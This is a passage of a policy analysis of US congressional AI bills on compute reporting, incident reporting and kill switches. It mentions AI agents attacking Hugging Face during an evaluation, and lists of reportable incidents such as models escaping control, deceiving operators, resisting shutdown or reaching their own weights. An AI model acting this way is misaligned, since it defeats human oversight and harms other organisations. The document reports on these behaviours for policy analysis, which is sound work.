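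Other parts of the bill were closer to the hawks' concerns. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, its ultimate owners and where it would use the product, and to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. These checks had no minimum size and were not limited to exports, so they could have applied to a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips in Virginia, a case BIS appears to have left out of its November 2026 rule. A Chinese company might still have avoided them by renting through a Delaware subsidiary, because the bill counted any company formed under American law as a "United States person".

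Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to follow federal standards for protecting model weights and report on how they did so. Before releasing a model, they would have had to run an evaluation designed by the new office and send it the results. The office could then have taken 90 days to review the model and could have forbidden its release. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

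The sponsors made their case almost entirely on security grounds. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan) said the new office would help defend frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024) highlighted King's seat on the Armed Services Committee. The bill stated that American industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries.

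The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee days before that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Its failure is weak evidence of how senators viewed compute reporting, because the committee had almost no time to consider it, and a senator who disliked licensing had good reason to oppose the power to block releases, regardless of their view on listing data centres.

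Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's September 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), relies on testing. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts a company as a developer once the company takes steps to start such a training run. The Energy Department could ask the developer for its code, training data, model weights and "detailed information regarding the training". A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

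Officials could presumably use that power to ask how much compute a run had used. But the bill does not require developers to announce a run, so officials would first have to know whom to ask. It also gives the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage" and of cloud computing. Continuous monitoring would give the government far more information than BIS's quarterly forms, but the bill only requires proposals for it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and does not appear to have had a vote.

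### Reports on what goes wrong

Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the commerce secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The bill's definition of a dangerous model does not mention compute. The secretary could include compute among the "other" thresholds, but would have to give particular weight to what a model can do.

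A covered developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about any of these:

- behaviour that suggests a model is trying to escape human control, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission
- theft of model weights, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success
- abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with building weapons
- evidence that a model can greatly speed up the development of more advanced AI
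- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented.

A company that didn't comply could pay up to $2 million a day. The department would have to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

The bill addresses the fear that reporting leads to regulation. Federal, state and local governments could not use a developer's report to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it, but they could use the report to prevent or respond to a national-security risk. The Commerce Department cited national security when it cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, so this exception might allow a similar order based on a company's own report.

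The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, has a much shorter deadline. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If lives were at immediate risk, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident do not require that any harm has occurred.

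Large developers would also have to send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. BIS's 2024 rule would also have required quarterly reports, but on training plans. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the same day with Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about stopping AI models. It would require the largest companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Companies would have 15 days to report such incidents to the department. They would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

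The incidents listed in the bill include a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing, gaining access to its own weights, or unintentionally killing ten people or causing $100 million in damage. They do not include Chinese hackers copying the weights, so of the three House bills, this one does the least for a legislator worried about theft.

### How the bills would have handled the July intrusion

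OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If the bills had been in force, the company would have had to report a loss of control by 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and by 27 July under Nathaniel Moran's bill. Moran's bill exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, but the exemption probably would not have applied because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

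The Kill Switch Act fits the intrusion less well, although its sponsors cite the attack as a reason to pass it. Its definition of an incident covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the models left the test when they entered another company's network, and OpenAI could respond that they were still trying to complete it. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence covering any model that escapes from a test.

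These deadlines might not have informed officials any sooner, because OpenAI itself disclosed the incident within days. A legal deadline matters more when a company would prefer not to disclose an incident.

### Deciding which companies must comply

Two of the House bills use compute to determine who must report incidents. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. It adds together the operations used in the original training and in later stages such as fine-tuning, whereas BIS's draft had left open whether to combine them.

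The Kill Switch Act measures compute in money. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at market prices, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Assume, as before, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or

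(5 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the price of computing halves, the same sum buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold rises automatically as chips improve. The Homeland Security Department would also have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would make the updates.

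Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. This would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods let developers build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

Neither bill would make developers report their compute, so officials would have no direct way to check who is above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's register would list the names, offices, owners and contacts of "large" developers, but nothing about their chips or training runs. Hawks might value the ownership records, because a privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which could reveal a Chinese investor.

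To count as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. On the same assumptions, the computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, so a company could complete seven runs and still fall below the spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no revenue would also stay off the register. *Congress moves at tech pace* expresses hope that the register will finally show who works at the frontier, and criticizes SSI, an AI company worth $32 billion with some 320 words on its website. The bill may not put SSI on the register if the company has little revenue.

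Such companies would still have to report critical incidents if they crossed 10²⁶ operations, but officials might not know the companies existed until they reported one. Supporters of compute reporting could therefore present it to the Republicans behind these bills as a way to enforce duties those legislators have already proposed.

A separate proposal to require environmental reports from data centres above 50 megawatts might also provide some of the missing information. Fifty megawatts can power about 36,000 H100s, roughly a third of the cluster threshold in the 2024 rule. If the reports gave each site's location and electricity use, officials could estimate its compute. But the proposal gives hawks no security reason to vote for it, and they may see it as another obstacle to building data centres in the United States.

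### Has Congress moved from compute to incidents?

The Senate's main negotiations in 2026 have also moved away from compute. In September, Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were drafting a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays an account of the draft from aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It would apply to the models with "the most advanced capabilities". The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they do not appear to have published a text.

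| Bill | Role of compute | What companies would report | To whom, and when | Civil penalty | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Owners report large clusters, and 10²⁶ operations decides which developers must comply | Cluster sites and owners, security measures, test results, risky foreign customers | Commerce, on dates it would set | Up to $1 million a day | Died in January 2025 |
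| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | 10²⁶ operations decides who must comply, and officials would propose compute monitoring | Code, data, weights and training details | Energy, on request | At least $1 million a day | In committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (2026) | Dropped, though Commerce could bring it back | Incidents, dangerous abilities, theft of weights | Commerce, within 7 days | Up to $2 million a day | In committee |
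| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | $100 million of compute helps decide who must comply | Serious incidents, mainly loss of control | Homeland Security, within 15 days | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 10²⁶ operations helps decide who must comply | Incidents, theft of weights, internal risks, owners | Commerce, within 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million a day for most violations | In committee, with a new version in preparation |
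| Senate draft (2026) | Apparently dropped | Not public | Not public | Not public | Under negotiation in September |

There is no evidence that any legislator who wanted reports on clusters came to prefer reports on incidents, although the bills in the table seem to move in that direction. The 2024 bill would have listed clusters, the 2025 bill only calls for ideas about monitoring them, and the 2026 bills cover incidents. But the apparent move away from listing clusters rests on the 2024 bill alone, which existed for two weeks, and none of its five sponsors leads any of the later bills.

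Judging by the terms that are public, none of the six proposals would clearly require a developer to give notice before a training run. That form of compute reporting came from the Biden administration. Members of Congress had never put it in these bills, so Congress can't have moved away from it.

There are good reasons for the change in what reports contain. Incident reports cover thefts and escapes, which chip counts miss. They also cast less suspicion on companies that have done nothing wrong, which may make them easier for Republicans to support. However, officials learn about a problem only after it appears. Moran's bill partly addresses this by making some dangerous abilities reportable before anyone uses them, although a developer must still discover the ability first.

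### What moved the sponsors

The July intrusion cannot have been the original cause of the House bills, because work on them began before it was disclosed. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June, according to the *Media* page of the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The text of Nathaniel Moran's incident bill is stamped 23 June. The text of the Kill Switch Act is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and a week before OpenAI traced it.

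The intrusion gave the sponsors an argument for the bill and a good time to introduce it. The bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, opens its case for the bill with the attack. Two weeks later, Lieu argued on television that further hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

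The intrusion may also have changed the FRONTIER Act. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and the July text, dated two days after OpenAI traced the attack, cut this to 72 hours. But the sponsors had seven weeks to make the change and may have done so before anyone knew about the intrusion.

The clearest case of a bill that followed the attack is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Mike Lawler and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer announced on 9 September, citing the Hugging Face incident. Lawler, a New York Republican with a record on China, also sponsored the Remote Access Security Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, but would not make developers report anything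 to the government. Lawler was willing to regulate who rents chips and to respond to a domestic accident, but he treated these as separate subjects.

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic on 12 June influenced at least one sponsor. In an opinion article, Lieu called the order "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complained that officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would also replace such improvised orders with a set procedure. The commerce secretary would have to explain the danger and state what would end the restriction, and a final order would need a written factual basis. Anthropic complained that it received no such details in June.

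The sponsors of the 2026 bills rarely cited China as a reason for them. Nathaniel Moran and Lieu talked about keeping humans in control. The argument about American leadership came mostly from outside supporters. Mark Beall, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, said of the Kill Switch Act that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". A representative of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called shutdown powers a national-security necessity for guaranteeing American leadership.

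The Hawley and Blumenthal bill shows the clearest distrust of technology companies. It counts serious damage to economic competition, civil liberties or labour markets as an "adverse AI incident", alongside weapons and loss of control. It also asks officials to consider "potential nationalization" if an AI far beyond human ability seems likely. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* emphasised that the bill would force developers to submit models for testing before release. The bill also covers a foreign adversary's use of AI as a weapon, as one danger among several. The FRONTIER Act, which shows a milder distrust, would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed assessors and the Government Accountability Office to check each year that those assessors were independent of the industry.

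Voters gave the sponsors another reason. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI. Sponsors have an interest in quoting such a poll, and people can support an off switch without caring much about it. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That result came too late to explain the July bills, and the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. The result could still influence Republicans in the next Congress.

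Republican leaders were less supportive. According to WLRN, President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The few Republicans who sponsored a reporting bill in 2026 therefore took some political risk, which makes their sponsorship better evidence of conviction than a vote for a chip bill that the leadership supports.

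### Nathaniel Moran's case

Nathaniel Moran is the closest match to the kind of legislator advocates of compute reporting want to persuade. He is a conservative Republican on the House China committee who supports mandatory reports from American developers. His incident bill also covers the theft of model weights, which is the basis of the advocates' best argument to hawks.

But his stated reasons are different. The press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, does not mention China. It quotes him as wanting AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight", and saying that the rule of law should apply to this new frontier. He may have made a stronger case about China to colleagues in private.

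The design of the bill supports the press release. If Moran had written it mainly to protect American technology from China, he would probably have covered distillation, which the China committee complains about most, but the bill lists only theft of the weights themselves. Certain congressional leaders and committee chairs must be told about urgent reports, but not the chair of Moran's own China committee or the chairs of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which oversee export controls. Officials could pass reports to the intelligence agencies, so the information might still help against spies.

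LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran, a Republican, as the bill's only sponsor and records no action after it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Beall described Moran as leading "a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party", but his sponsorship alone does not show that the China committee has changed its position.

### Obernolte's change of position

Jay Obernolte's stated position shifted further than Moran's. In 2024 he argued that the Defense Production Act did not allow the Commerce Department to demand reports from AI companies. Two years later he introduced a bill that would send the same department incident reports, risk summaries and lists of owners, using Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that Biden's reporting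 rule did not include.

His two positions are consistent if his objection in 2024 was to the legal basis, because the FRONTIER Act would be a statute. He also had another reason, largely unrelated to China, to want a federal law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a national framework, and the industry has long preferred one national standard to many state laws.

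Obernolte works with the hawks on other subjects. In June 2026 he and John Moolenaar, the China committee's chairman, introduced a bill to ban dangerous Chinese robots, according to House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026). Moolenaar is not a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, however. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors and shows the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

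Obernolte's support may have limits. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If he stays out, Trahan can still pass the bill through the new Democratic House, but she will lose the Republican who could best explain to Senate sceptics why he came to support reporting.

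In November, Republican Nathaniel Moran and Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began with more than two dozen House members. They plan to help write AI bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so legislators will have to reintroduce most of these proposals. Neither the reported changes to the FRONTIER Act nor the caucus's announced aims would make companies report their clusters or training runs.
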